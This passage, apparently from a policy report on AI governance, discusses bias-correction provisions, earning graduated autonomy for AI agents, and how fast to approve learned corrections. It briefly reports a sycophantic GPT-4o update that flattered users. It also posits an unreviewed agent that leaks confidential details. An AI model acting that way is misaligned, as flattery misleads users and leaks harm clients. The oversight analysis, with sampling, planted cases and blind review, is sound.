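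The amendments also let providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. For deployers, and for systems outside the high-risk category, the text specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. It permits but doesn't require checks for such bias.

Another provision could discourage improvements. A provider that put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A provider might therefore put off a useful correction to avoid the cost of full compliance. Adding one written rule may not count as a significant change, but retraining the model might.

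### More freedom for agents that prove reliable

Many developers and governments now favour graduated autonomy for AI agents, in which people approve most actions at first and the organisation relaxes this requirement as the agent proves reliable. Supporters argue that nobody can carefully approve every step of a long task, and that agents should earn their freedom rather than get it by default. Reviewers can then concentrate on actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. Singapore, for example, asks organisations in its guidance for agents to keep human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set.

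This is a decision about permission, and it doesn't require the agent to learn anything. Suppose the broker's agent has fixed weights and no memory. Reviewers check 300 of its meeting invitations, find nothing wrong, and let it send the next ones without review. The broker now knows more about the agent, but the agent hasn't changed since the first day.

An agent's behaviour can also improve without any change in its freedom to act. For example, it may learn from a correction never to send client details outside a claim, while the broker still approves every email.

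Confusing the two can lead to mistakes:

- A good record with meeting invitations says little about client files, so the broker should grant freedom for one kind of action at a time.
- The record belongs to the version that earned it. If the supplier changes the model, or the agent starts using new lessons, some of the old evidence no longer applies. A system that learns every few hours may never keep the same behaviour long enough to earn much freedom.
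- Relaxing approval reduces the feedback. Once nobody reviews the invitations, the broker won't notice if they start to include confidential details. It should keep checking a random sample and restore approval if the error rate rises.

A high approval rate isn't enough to justify more freedom either, since tired reviewers approve almost everything. The broker needs evidence from planted cases or blind second review.

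### Is it better to approve lessons quickly or slowly?

The argument for acting quickly is that a known error keeps doing harm while a committee considers the correction. If the hospital's alert misses a type of emergency, each week of testing exposes more patients to the fault. Slow approval can also lead staff to invent their own workarounds, which nobody tests or records.

The case for caution is that a software update can reach everyone at once. A bad threshold can affect patients at every hospital that uses the software, while a careless doctor affects only their own patients. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had mostly looked good in tests, and it reached users within two days.

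A calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose one lesson in ten is bad. A good lesson would prevent two harmful errors a week, and a bad one would cause 20 a week. Testing takes four weeks and catches 80% of the bad lessons.

- **Cost of waiting:** 0.9 × 2 × 4 = 7.2 errors that a good lesson would have prevented.
- **Benefit of testing:** 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 errors avoided for each week that a bad lesson would otherwise have stayed in use.

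Testing is worthwhile if people would take more than about 4.5 weeks (7.2 / 1.6) to notice and withdraw a bad lesson. If they would notice within a week, releasing the lesson immediately does less harm than testing it first.

Fast approval suits mistakes that users notice at once and can easily reverse, such as a broken date function. It is much riskier for privacy leaks, security holes and missed diagnoses, which may stay hidden for months. Better monitoring makes faster approval safer, but it can't reverse some harms, such as the leak of a file.

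An organisation can often stop the harm before it decides what the system should learn. On the day of the rejected email, the broker could place a two-week block on all client attachments to colleagues outside the claim. This would give the compliance officer time to test a permanent rule with the right exceptions. LiSA's separate thresholds for permissive and restrictive rules follow similar reasoning. But blocking can also do harm, as in the emergency department example, so someone on duty needs the authority to lift the block.

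Slow approval can still be careless. Someone who approves 50 proposed lessons in a row can become as inattentive as someone who clicks through 50 permission prompts. The broker could check for this by planting a few lessons already known to be bad.
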